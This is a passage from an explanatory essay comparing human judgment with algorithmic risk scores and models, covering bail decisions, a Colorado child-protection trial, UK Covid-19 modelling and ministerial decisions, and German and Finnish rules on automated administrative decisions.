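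Much of the gain came from the defendants whom the system rated riskiest. Judges released about half of the top 1 percent, although people in this group failed to appear at 3.6 times the overall rate and were rearrested at 2.4 times the overall rate. Judges also jailed many people with low scores, so the simulated court could jail high-risk defendants and release low-risk ones in their place.

In 2019, New York rewrote its rules on when judges may set bail, so the 2018 estimates are not a forecast for the city today. They are still the clearest illustration of what can be lost when a person makes a decision that depends on a prediction.

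### A thousand invented defendants

An example with invented numbers shows where such gains come from. A court uses a risk score to divide 1,000 defendants into five groups of 200. If the court released everyone, 5 percent of the lowest-risk group and 50 percent of the highest-risk group would fail to appear, and the total across all five groups would be 210 people.

The judges jail 200 people. They jail people from the riskier groups more often, but also jail some people with low scores. The table compares their choices with those of two courts that jail only from the top of the ranking.

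| Share who would fail to appear | Judges jail | Ranking jails, same number | Ranking jails, same failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 80 | 200 | 118 |
| **Total jailed** | **200** | **200** | **118** |
| **Failures to appear** | **151** | **110** | **151** |

The judges prevent 59 failures, because 59 of the people they jail would not have come back. A court that fills the same 200 places from the highest-risk group prevents 100, so failures drop from 151 to 110, or by 27 percent. It could instead jail 118 people from that group and prevent the same 59 failures with 41 percent fewer people in jail. If it jailed 150 people from that group, it would have 135 failures, so it would have both fewer people in jail and fewer failures than under the judges.

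The ranking can't determine which of these results the court should choose. It also leaves many mistakes, since even in the court that jails 118 people, half of them would have turned up for trial.

### What jailed defendants would have done

The example relied on information that no real court has. A court using the ranking to fill 200 places would jail the same 80 people from the highest group as the judges did, plus another 120 from that group whom the judges released. Court records show how many of those 120 failed to appear, which in the example is 60. To make room for them, the court would release 120 people from the lower groups whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how many of these would have failed to appear.

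The example assumed that the 120 people jailed in the lower-scoring groups would have behaved like released people with the same scores, which put their failures to appear at 19. But a judge may have jailed a low-scoring man because he said in court that he was about to leave the state, which his record doesn't show. If 60 of the 120 would have failed to appear, the ranking's advantage disappears. Judges would need to be very good at spotting hidden risks for that to happen, but the records alone can't rule it out.

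Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges to get round this problem. New York assigns cases to whichever judge is on shift, so a strict judge and a lenient judge in the same courtroom see a similar mix of defendants over time. Suppose each sees 1,000 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict judge releases 800.

1. Start with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. The records show whether each of them came back to court.
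2. Rank those 900 by risk score and remove the 100 with the highest scores, as if the machine had jailed them.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 800, and compare them with the failures among the 800 people whom the strict judge released.

Both groups are now the same size, so if the machine's group has fewer failures, the machine picked the additional 100 people to jail better than the strict judge did. The machine only removed people from a group that had gone free, so every outcome in both groups is known and no one has to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

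The comparison of strict and lenient judges never lets the machine release someone whom the lenient judge jailed, but a full ranking would release many such people. For the simulation behind the largest figures, the researchers therefore had to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The comparison is good evidence that the machine ranks people better. The size of the gain is less certain, and the published estimates give it as "up to" a certain amount.

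### Judges who override a recommendation

Few courts would consider letting a machine jail people by itself, so the more practical question is what happens when judges see a machine's recommendation and can reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The machine was a simple points system based on factors such as age and earlier arrests, and it recommended jail for about 16 percent of defendants.

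The judges' *override rate*, the share of machine recommendations they changed, was 18 percent. They rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to jail. The advice still influenced them. The share of defendants they released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to jail.

A judge might override the machine only because they prefer to release more people than its designers did. To rule this out, the researchers compared each judge with a version of the machine that released the same share of defendants. They defined misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ended. Ninety percent of the judges released people who had a higher rate of misconduct than those the machine would have released. On average, the difference was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent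 more misconduct.

Here too, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants. If they had not used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, the same records would have been compatible with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the machine. A more cautious estimate, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still put the share at 87 percent.

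Overall, the judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to release. Among the people they released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an expected 14.7 percent if the court had released everybody. According to Angelova and colleagues, 69 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error. Jail still prevented one or two cases of misconduct for every 17 people held. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so there were about 13.2 cases for every 100 defendants, compared with an expected 14.7 if everyone had been released.

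The other 10 percent of judges did better than the machine. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for people with similar records, so their advantage probably came from information that the machine lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant who had been released was arrested for a serious violent crime. Years of experience and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

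The procedure may explain part of this poor record. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. A defender of human judgment could fairly object that the court hardly used it, even though a person made the final decision.

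### A trial in Wisconsin

The New York and mid-Atlantic studies had to estimate what would have happened if decisions had been made differently. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers instead ran an experiment. In a random half of the cases, the judge received a recommendation for or against cash bail and the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. In the other half, the judge decided without them.

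Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, including Kosuke Imai, the political scientist who led the first analysis of the trial, studied 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decisions differed from the machine's recommendations in 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen them, and in about 25 percent when the judge had. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but it did not make them more accurate. The judge demanded cash bail about equally often with and without the advice, so the advice had more effect on which people had to pay than on how many.

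The machine alone did worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in a quarter, and many of the additional defendants would have caused no trouble if released. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was too harsh in the same way when given the same facts. That result is weak evidence about current models because they are much more capable and Llama 3 had only a dozen facts about each person.

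This result and the findings from New York can both be true, because the studies tested different things. Kleinberg's team and Angelova's team made the machine release as many people as the judges did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Wisconsin researchers tested the machine's recommendations, which also depended on a cut-off that somebody had chosen. In the invented court, jailing the top two groups in the ranking would mean jailing 400 people, of whom 250 would have come back anyway. Another 60 of the people released would fail to come back, which makes 310 mistakes. The judges make 292, because 151 of the people they release fail to come back and 141 of the people they jail would have. The machine ranks defendants better than the judges do, but its cut-off is so strict that it makes more mistakes overall.

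The comparison also depends on how heavily each of the two mistakes is weighted. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable to the machine if unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as an unanticipated failure to appear. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if unnecessary bail counted only about a third as much as failing to anticipate a violent crime. At lower weights the results were inconclusive, and the machine was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

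The trial's results were interim, covering around 40 percent of the enrolled cases, and may reflect the habits of very few judges. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the wider literature, similarly finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection in Colorado

The best evidence that a person and a machine can work well together comes from outside the courts. Child protection agencies receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to choose which families an investigator should visit. They send an investigator for about 30 percent of reports.

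*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; analysis revised February 2026) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for these teams, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random set of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 based mainly on the family's history with the agency. Children with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5 percent chance of entering foster care within two years, compared with 48 percent for children with a score of 20. The teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions where they had access to it.

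Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A combined index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, also fell, by a barely statistically significant amount. The agency achieved this without investigating more families, because its teams investigated more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who weren't.

The workers didn't always choose the children with the highest scores to investigate, because they had just heard the new allegation read aloud and the system had no access to it. A child with no history at the agency might have a low score but need an immediate visit because a caller had described sexual abuse. Another child might have a high score because of old reports, even though the new call described nothing that the law treats as abuse. Grimon and Mills think the score reduced the effort teams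 spent piecing together a family's past, which let them concentrate on what had changed.

The trial did not test decisions made by the machine alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. The researchers instead estimated how the machine would have performed alone, and concluded that workers who had the score would probably have done better. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial itself, since it again involves outcomes that nobody observed.

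| Study | Person with advice compared with person alone | Machine alone compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues, New York | No comparison | Better in a simulation |
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic city | No comparison | Better than 90% of judges who had its advice |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, Wisconsin | No significant difference | Worse, with more unnecessary cash bail |
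| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Fewer injuries to children | Probably worse than workers with the score |

The difference between Colorado and the mid-Atlantic city makes sense given what the people knew. The social workers had a detailed, recent account that the machine lacked, and they could discuss it with several colleagues. The bail judges had a short report, much of which the machine had already used, and they added little to it except noise.

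A person may also help simply because the machine is bad. According to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, roughly 85 percent of the fraud accusations that Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, made by itself were false. When officials worked with the system, about 44 percent were false. The essay generally argues that adding human review to a statistical tool produces more mistakes, but in this case the officials roughly halved the error rate. Nevada's unemployment appeals raise the separate question of whether reviewers can find a machine's mistakes once those are rare.

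### Which mistakes count

These comparisons all depend on what counts as a good decision. A person who misses a hearing because the bus was late and a person who flees the state have both failed to appear. Someone who thinks only the second should go to jail will find the New York figures less impressive. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only violent crime, and again weighting each offence by its estimated cost to society. The results hardly changed, so it is unlikely that most judges appeared to decide poorly merely because they were concentrating on the serious cases.

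Jail does harm that a misconduct rate doesn't measure. A defendant who spends three weeks in a cell may lose a job or a flat, even if a court later acquits him. In the mid-Atlantic city, releasing everyone would have freed about 1,950 more people a year, and the researchers estimated that this would have added about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits. Using the machine at the judges' existing release rates would have saved around $2.8 million a year by reducing misconduct. On these estimates, how many people the city jails matters about twenty times more than whether judges or the machine rank them.

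A judge may also have aims that a prediction leaves out. For example, a judge may correctly see that a 19-year-old is risky and still release him because jail would do him particular harm. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) returned to the New York records to separate such preferences from errors. For each of the 25 judges with the most cases, they tested whether any consistent set of preferences, together with any private information, could explain the judge's decisions. They tried several assumptions, such as that a judge might treat defendants differently by age or by the seriousness of the charge.

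For at least 20 percent of these judges, no such explanation worked. Their common mistake was not distinguishing enough between high-risk and low-risk defendants. The 20 percent figure is much lower than the 90 percent from the mid-Atlantic city, partly because the test is very generous to judges. A judge could still pass it while predicting badly, or fail it because of an unusual aim that the researchers didn't allow for, such as special leniency towards married defendants. For the judges who failed, a statistical rule would have done at least as well across a range of views about how bad it is to jail a defendant.

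An arrest depends on what a person does and on where the police patrol, so a model that predicts new arrests may rate people as riskier because they live on a heavily policed street. Similarly, the Colorado score predicted foster care placement, which partly reflects the agency's own earlier decisions. Grimon and Mills sensibly judged the tool on hospital records, which its developers had not used. A tool that repeated the agency's past decisions without finding children in danger would not be expected to reduce injuries.

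The evidence on race doesn't consistently favour people or machines. In New York, the researchers required their simulated court to keep the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail no higher than their share among all defendants. Failures to appear still fell by 23.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, so the restriction reduced the improvement by less than two percentage points. In Wisconsin, the machine would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, especially on non-white defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of that trial, found that the advice had no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, but found some signs that it widened the gap between men and women. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller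 racial disparities than the machine, and the more accurate judges tended to be among them.

In Colorado, the workers and the risk score seem to have corrected for each other. Teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk, while teams with it investigated fewer low-risk Black children. But in a simulation, decisions based on the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than the workers' decisions did. Black children made up only about 4 percent of the sample, so the finding about them needs confirmation elsewhere.

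A risk score also gives little guidance on what to do about a risk. It estimates what will happen if a court releases someone under the usual conditions, but the right response to a 40 percent chance that a defendant will miss a hearing might be addiction treatment or a phone call the day before. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city were much more likely to attach conditions such as counselling, and less likely to demand money. The Colorado teams may have similarly looked for families a visit would help, which aren't always the families at greatest risk. A machine could learn to predict the effect of treatment or a visit, but it would need data from courts or agencies that had tried them on comparable people.

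### How much of the gain survives

The machine's advantage in ranking can vanish entirely when a judge keeps the final choice. This happened on average in the mid-Atlantic city, where the people judges released did worse than a random selection would have. The study had no group of judges who decided without the advice, so the judges might have done even worse alone. In Wisconsin, the machine offered no gain in the first place, because its recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions.

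The result also depends on which recommendations judges accept. In the invented court, following the ranking would move 120 people into jail and 120 out. If the judges accepted a random half of those changes, they would get about half the benefit. If they accepted only the advice to jail, failures would fall from 151 to 91, but the number of people in jail would rise from 200 to 320. If they accepted only the advice to release, the number in jail would fall to 80, but failures would rise to 170.

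Judges respond unevenly to algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions had stayed the same and the judges had only gained an explicit recommendation.

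Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. A judge who releases someone against advice will have to justify the decision if that person commits a crime, while one who followed the advice can cite it in defence. This would also explain judges' behaviour before elections. On this account, part of the effect of machine advice does not come from better information, and a court that wants only the information could show judges the score without the recommendation.

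Courts could keep more of the gain by letting only the best judges override the machine, but they would struggle to identify those judges. The mid-Atlantic judges had about 600 cases each on average, and the researchers considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A court could more easily evaluate the reasons for overrides. If judges had to record the information they had that the machine lacked, the court could pool all its judges' cases and check whether overrides based on, for example, an out-of-state address led to better results than following the machine. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges gave that factor too much weight. The court could then stop accepting reasons that made decisions worse, and judges would keep the final choice in cases where they had something to add.

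## British pandemic models and the ministers who used them

The simulation models that British ministers consulted during the Covid-19 pandemic covered the whole population, whereas a bail judge's risk score concerns one defendant. Ministers always made the final decisions. People have since argued about how well ministers used the models and whether they took responsibility for those decisions.

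### How a model arrives at a number of deaths

The best-known model came from Imperial College London. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a simulation built for pandemic influenza. They used census and other records to create a virtual Great Britain, in which each person belonged to a household and many also had a school or workplace. Infected people could pass the virus to anyone they lived, studied or worked with, or met at random in the community.

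At the start of the simulated epidemic, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average, a figure called the reproduction number, or R. The average gap between one infection and the next is six and a half days, so 100 infections lead to 240 about a week later, then 576, then about 1,380. Growth slows as more people become immune, and by the end 81 percent of the population has been infected.

The team then applied a fatality rate to each age group, from 0.002 percent for children under ten to 9.3 percent for people aged eighty and over. The overall rate was 0.9 percent. The full simulation gave 510,000 deaths, and a rough hand calculation gives a similar figure. If 81 percent of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people were infected, that would be about 53 million people, and 0.9 percent of them is about 470,000 deaths.

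Small changes in the assumptions greatly change this total. The team considered fatality rates from 0.4 to 1.4 percent plausible, which gives 210,000 to 740,000 deaths in the hand calculation. Raising the initial R from 2.0 to 2.6 increased the simulated total from 410,000 to 550,000.

To simulate a policy, the researchers changed how often people met. For household quarantine, they assumed that half of households would comply, and that their members would cut contacts in the community by 75 percent while doubling contacts at home. These were plausible guesses about a situation nobody in Britain had experienced. An epidemic with an R of 2.4 shrinks only if infectious contacts fall by more than 58 percent, so a moderate error about compliance could make the difference between a shrinking epidemic and a growing one.

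The results are therefore scenarios, which show what would happen under certain assumptions, rather than forecasts of what will happen, such as how many cases there will be next week. Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chaired the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that ministers failed to grasp this distinction. The Imperial team calculated the figure of 510,000 deaths by assuming that nobody took any precautions, which it called unlikely, so the lower number of deaths that spring didn't refute the figure. Such a scenario is hard to test directly because no government would let it happen, but researchers can check the fatality rate and other assumptions as evidence comes in.

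### What ministers knew in March 2020

The Imperial team published its report on 16 March 2020. It compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic, with suppression, which would push R below 1 and keep it there until a vaccine arrived. The table gives the results for an initial R of 2.4.

| Strategy | Projected deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times the supply |
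| Mitigation: home isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times surge capacity |
| Suppression: home isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within surge capacity |

Under suppression, distancing would have been in force for between 71 and 78 percent of the two years.

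Ferguson and his colleagues wrote that they had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, but they concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That conclusion depends on the further premise that avoiding a quarter of a million deaths and overwhelmed hospitals justified the harm suppression would cause. Most people would probably have agreed, but the simulation could not establish this, because it did not estimate how a year of interrupted school affects children.

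Ministers' advisers had seen some of this work earlier. On 10 March, Ferguson emailed Ben Warner, an adviser in 10 Downing Street, an Imperial paper about when to introduce restrictions. He was extremely keen for Boris Johnson, the prime minister, to see it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023). By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and that merely slowing the virus might not prevent hospitals from being overwhelmed, according to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The Saudi Gazette described a photograph of a Downing Street whiteboard with a graph labelled "100,000+ people dying in corridors".

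On 16 March, the government advised people to isolate if ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. A week later, Johnson ordered a lockdown in a televised address.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK's four governments did "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It found that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary. It rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down at all.

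Ministers' decisions that week partly reflected their scientists' advice. The science blog julesandjames (2023) argues that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the main source of scientific advice to ministers, was not pressing for much faster action, because it still believed that the epidemic was doubling no faster than every five days. *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, by Pym for the BBC, reports that the Inquiry also found that SAGE's experts were cautious about lockdown. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later said scientists had been "wrong" to think that measures short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave, according to BBC News.

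Ministers had contributed to the modellers' caution by not saying what they wanted. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), told the Inquiry that SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, was slow to study lockdowns in detail. He had not been sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Modellers were therefore guessing at a value judgment that was for ministers to make, and their guess affected which options ministers saw.

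### The arithmetic of a week's delay

If infections double every four days, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in a week. If the government had introduced the same measures a week earlier, the epidemic would have been about 30 percent as large when they began. If the measures had worked equally well and deaths had fallen in proportion, about 70 percent of the deaths would have been avoided.

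The Inquiry reported a smaller effect. It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 percent, or about 23,000, which implies an actual total of about 48,000. The next table applies the simple calculation to that total. The first two doubling times are the ends of the range in Ferguson's later estimate for mid-March, from a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The third is the shortest that SAGE assumed, according to julesandjames.

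| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Deaths avoided by acting a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 days | 3.7 times | 35,000 (73%) |
| 4.2 days | 3.2 times | 33,000 (69%) |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 30,000 (62%) |
| 7.4 days | 1.9 times | 23,000 (48%) |

The last row shows the doubling time at which the simple calculation would match the Inquiry's estimate. That is much longer than Ferguson estimated or SAGE assumed.

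Ferguson told the Office for Statistics Regulation that the simulation had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, as the regulator's head, Humpherson (2026), explained in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The simulated measures therefore prevented growth in the week before 16 March, when the virus was spreading more freely. In the Inquiry's description, only the lockdown moves. If that were right, and the voluntary measures had already slowed the virus, a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented only a week of slower growth, which might have explained the difference.

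Something else must explain the gap. People may have become more careful before the government asked them to. The virus may have spread more slowly in some regions, and outbreaks in care homes may not shrink in proportion to the epidemic outside. Researchers also have to decide how to model changes in transmission over time, and reasonable choices can give quite different estimates of deaths.

The correction also affects how harshly ministers should be judged. In the simulated alternative, voluntary measures began on 9 March, four days before the Inquiry says the scale of the problem became clear. The 23,000 figure therefore estimates the harm from missing something that ministers and their advisers should perhaps have seen by 9 March, not the harm from hesitating between 16 and 23 March.

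Humpherson also objected to the Inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" how many fewer deaths there would have been. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word was too definitive, but replied that the finding about the lockdown's timing was based on all the evidence and did not change. That reply is fair, and the simple calculation suggests that delay may have caused even more deaths. Still, the Inquiry had criticised ministers for treating scenarios as predictions, and its own summary then presented a scenario with too much certainty.

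### Omicron in December 2021

By December 2021, Britain had vaccines, and its scientists had nearly two years of experience with the virus. The new Omicron variant was spreading much faster than the virus had in the first wave. Infections in England were doubling about every two days, according to *SAGE 99 minutes* (2021). At that rate, they would grow elevenfold in a week, compared with 3.4-fold if they doubled every four days.

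In its consensus statement of 8 December, SPI-M-O (2021) reported that, in almost all scenarios, keeping hospital admissions below earlier peaks would require a large cut in transmission, similar to the one during the January 2021 lockdown. Teams at LSHTM and the University of Warwick then tested more detailed options. The Warwick team simulated a return to an earlier stage of restrictions, starting on either 28 December or 1 January and ending on one of three dates between mid-January and late March.

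The scenarios depended heavily on facts that nobody yet knew. With no further government measures, deaths in the LSHTM model were 19 percent higher if protection from booster vaccines lasted four months rather than six. According to an update published by the UK government, Omicron patients would fill about half as many beds if they stayed in hospital for half as long as earlier patients, and the modellers could not predict how people would change their behaviour. Published scenarios ranged from 600 to 6,000 deaths a day without more action, according to The Spectator Australia's *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* (2022).

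Cabinet minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) record Johnson telling ministers that the data were not encouraging and that there was much they did not yet know. Shortly before Christmas, the Cabinet decided against another lockdown in England and kept the milder "Plan B", which included masks and working from home.

According to the Inquiry, over 30,000 people in the UK died with Covid-19 from November 2021 to June 2022. At 6,000 deaths a day, about as many would have died in five days, so the worst scenarios did not come true. Omicron turned out to be less severe than earlier variants. People may also have helped by seeing less of each other. *SAGE 101 minutes* (2021) gave this as one possible reason why growth seemed to be slowing by 23 December.

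The journalist Fraser Nelson argues that Britain nearly locked down because of scenarios that the modellers themselves may not have found credible. On his account, SAGE had set aside evidence from South Africa that Omicron was mild, and many ministers distrusted its advice enough to seek their own. Graham Medley, who had chaired SPI-M-O, told Nelson that the modellers had made sure the people they spoke to understood the scenarios. But even a minister who understands scenarios that span a tenfold range gets little help from them unless someone explains which end of the range the latest evidence supports.

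### Judging the decisions without hindsight

The Inquiry found that the governments' approach in late 2021 carried some risk and would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants, so Omicron's mildness doesn't show that the Cabinet chose well.

In an invented example, ministers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new variant is severe, in which case a lockdown would save 40,000 lives. If the variant is mild, a lockdown would save 2,000. The average is 5,800 lives. Ministers might disagree about whether that justifies a month of national restrictions, and some might care less about the average than about avoiding the worst case. If they decide against a lockdown, there is a 90 percent chance that the variant will be mild and their decision will seem right, whether or not their reasoning was sound.

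Whether ministers should have waited depends largely on what they could expect to learn and how much harm the delay could do. After 16 March 2020, they had little to gain by waiting. There was no vaccine, and even the best mitigation strategy in the Imperial report would have left hospitals with far more critical patients than beds. In December 2021, evidence about severity was arriving quickly and could reasonably have changed the decision. The Warwick scenarios also let ministers compare starting restrictions on different dates. Waiting was therefore easier to defend in 2021, although infections were growing so fast that a few days of bad news could have left ministers with very little time to act.

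### Ignoring a model and hiding behind one

In autumn 2020, ministers misused scientific advice in both ways within about six weeks. According to the Inquiry, the government introduced only weak restrictions in England despite warnings, when a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or avoided the one in November. At the end of October, ministers used draft worst-case scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, to help justify that second lockdown to the public. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for failed predictions.

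During the first wave, ministers often said that they were "following the science". The government used some version of the phrase at 15 of its 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance told the Inquiry that the phrase conflated advice with policy, and that there was a wish to "slightly hide behind" the science. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, rejected the criticism, saying that politicians there had considered the advice and decided for themselves. That may well be what happened in private, but the phrase suggested to the public that scientists had settled the matter, so voters could not tell which choices they should hold ministers responsible for.

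Ministers need to understand a model well enough to question it. Vallance wrote in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Anyone who doesn't understand doubling times can't judge the harm a week's delay will do. Hallett recommended a short course on modelling for decision-makers at the start of an emergency. They should be able to ask which assumption changes the result most, what evidence supports it and when better evidence will arrive, but they would not need to read computer code.

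Having several models helps ministers. Groups from Imperial, LSHTM, Warwick and Exeter compared their results at SPI-M-O before advice went to ministers. Medley estimated that reaching a consensus added at most two days, and Hallett thought the delay worthwhile. But with a four-day doubling time, infections grow by 41 percent in two days, so in the fastest phase of an epidemic ministers should see the first estimates while the groups are still comparing them. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share a mistaken assumption, such as a doubling time that is too long.

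Advisers also need to tell ministers how uncertain they are. SAGE's minutes only occasionally gave a level of confidence, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that they should have done so more consistently from the beginning. The minutes also left out minority views. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended giving ministers a single agreed view, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which scientist to believe. Advisers who present an agreed view could still say how confident they are in it and what evidence would change their minds.

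Outside experts can check advice only if they can see it. The government didn't publish the minutes of SAGE's meetings until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began. The files behind the Imperial report are now public too, in *CovidSim Report 9* by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, with a certificate of reproducibility. Reproducing the tables shows that the calculations can be repeated, but it doesn't test whether half of British households would have obeyed a quarantine.

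Even with a perfect epidemic model, ministers would have faced the hardest question, which was how much disruption to accept to prevent a given number of deaths. There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury told the Inquiry that it could not meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown. Ministers had estimates of deaths for each option but nothing comparable for lost jobs or schooling. Better economic models would have narrowed that gap, but ministers would still have had to decide what to accept.

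Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, came closer than most to saying this openly when she told the public on 23 April 2020 that science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgments. A minister announcing a lockdown could go further and explain which scenario the government had relied on, what harm it was willing to impose to avoid the deaths projected in that scenario, and what evidence would lead it to lift the restrictions. Parliament and voters could then challenge the minister's priorities without disputing the epidemiology.

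## German and Finnish laws that allow automation only where officials have no choice

German and Finnish laws broadly allow software to make bound decisions alone, meaning those where the law leaves officials no choice, and reserve discretionary decisions for people. The idea behind this rule is that the public would seem to lose little if software made a decision that involves no choice. A minister who orders a lockdown, by contrast, chooses between lawful options and can defend the choice in parliament.

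### Section 35a

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 January 2017 as part of a law modernising tax procedure, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Under the text in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

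Discretion concerns what the authority does once it knows the facts, while a margin of assessment concerns whether the case meets the statute's conditions. A vague term such as "suitable work" doesn't by itself give officials a margin of assessment, because German courts normally decide for themselves what the term means and whether it fits the facts. Officials have that margin only where courts accept their assessment because the courts could hardly repeat it, as with the marking of an oral exam.

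Suppose a town charges residents 120 euros a year for a parking permit. Because the amount is fixed, software could issue the bill under the state's own version of section 35a, but only if a legal provision permits automation for these bills. The licence fee that German households pay for public broadcasting has such a provision. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices fully automatically where they have no discretion or margin of assessment.

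A tax assessment is also a bound decision, since the tax follows from the statute and the taxpayer's income. A separate rule in Germany's Fiscal Code lets tax offices use software to issue the assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, such as something the taxpayer has written in the free-text field of the return. Tax offices that use software to pick out risky returns must also choose some at random for officials to examine.

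Suppose a resident loses her job and asks the town to waive a 120-euro fee. If local rules say the town may waive it where collecting it would be unfair, the town has discretion, and section 35a rules out an automated decision even if the answer is obvious. The software could still look up her income for the official.

When software handles a case, German law also requires the authority to take into account any relevant facts that the person reports and the automated process would miss. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied this duty together with section 35a. The duty would help a resident who writes that she sold her car in March, but only if someone reads her letter.

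Doyle's disability claim would not come under section 35a. German social security has a separate provision that allows automated decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it doesn't mention discretion. So the strict German rule does not apply to tax or social security, where authorities make enormous numbers of decisions.

### Finland's law of 2023

Finnish authorities had automated decisions for years without a general law on the subject. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, raised the problem in 2018 and 2019 when it reviewed bills that would have let the immigration service automate decisions. Under the constitution, public power needs a basis in statute and people have a right to good administration. Officials are also personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, and anyone an official has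 wronged can seek damages and the official's punishment. If software refuses a residence permit, it is unclear which official would be answerable. The committee therefore pressed for general legislation. In November 2019, Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Maija Sakslin also criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without a proper legal basis.

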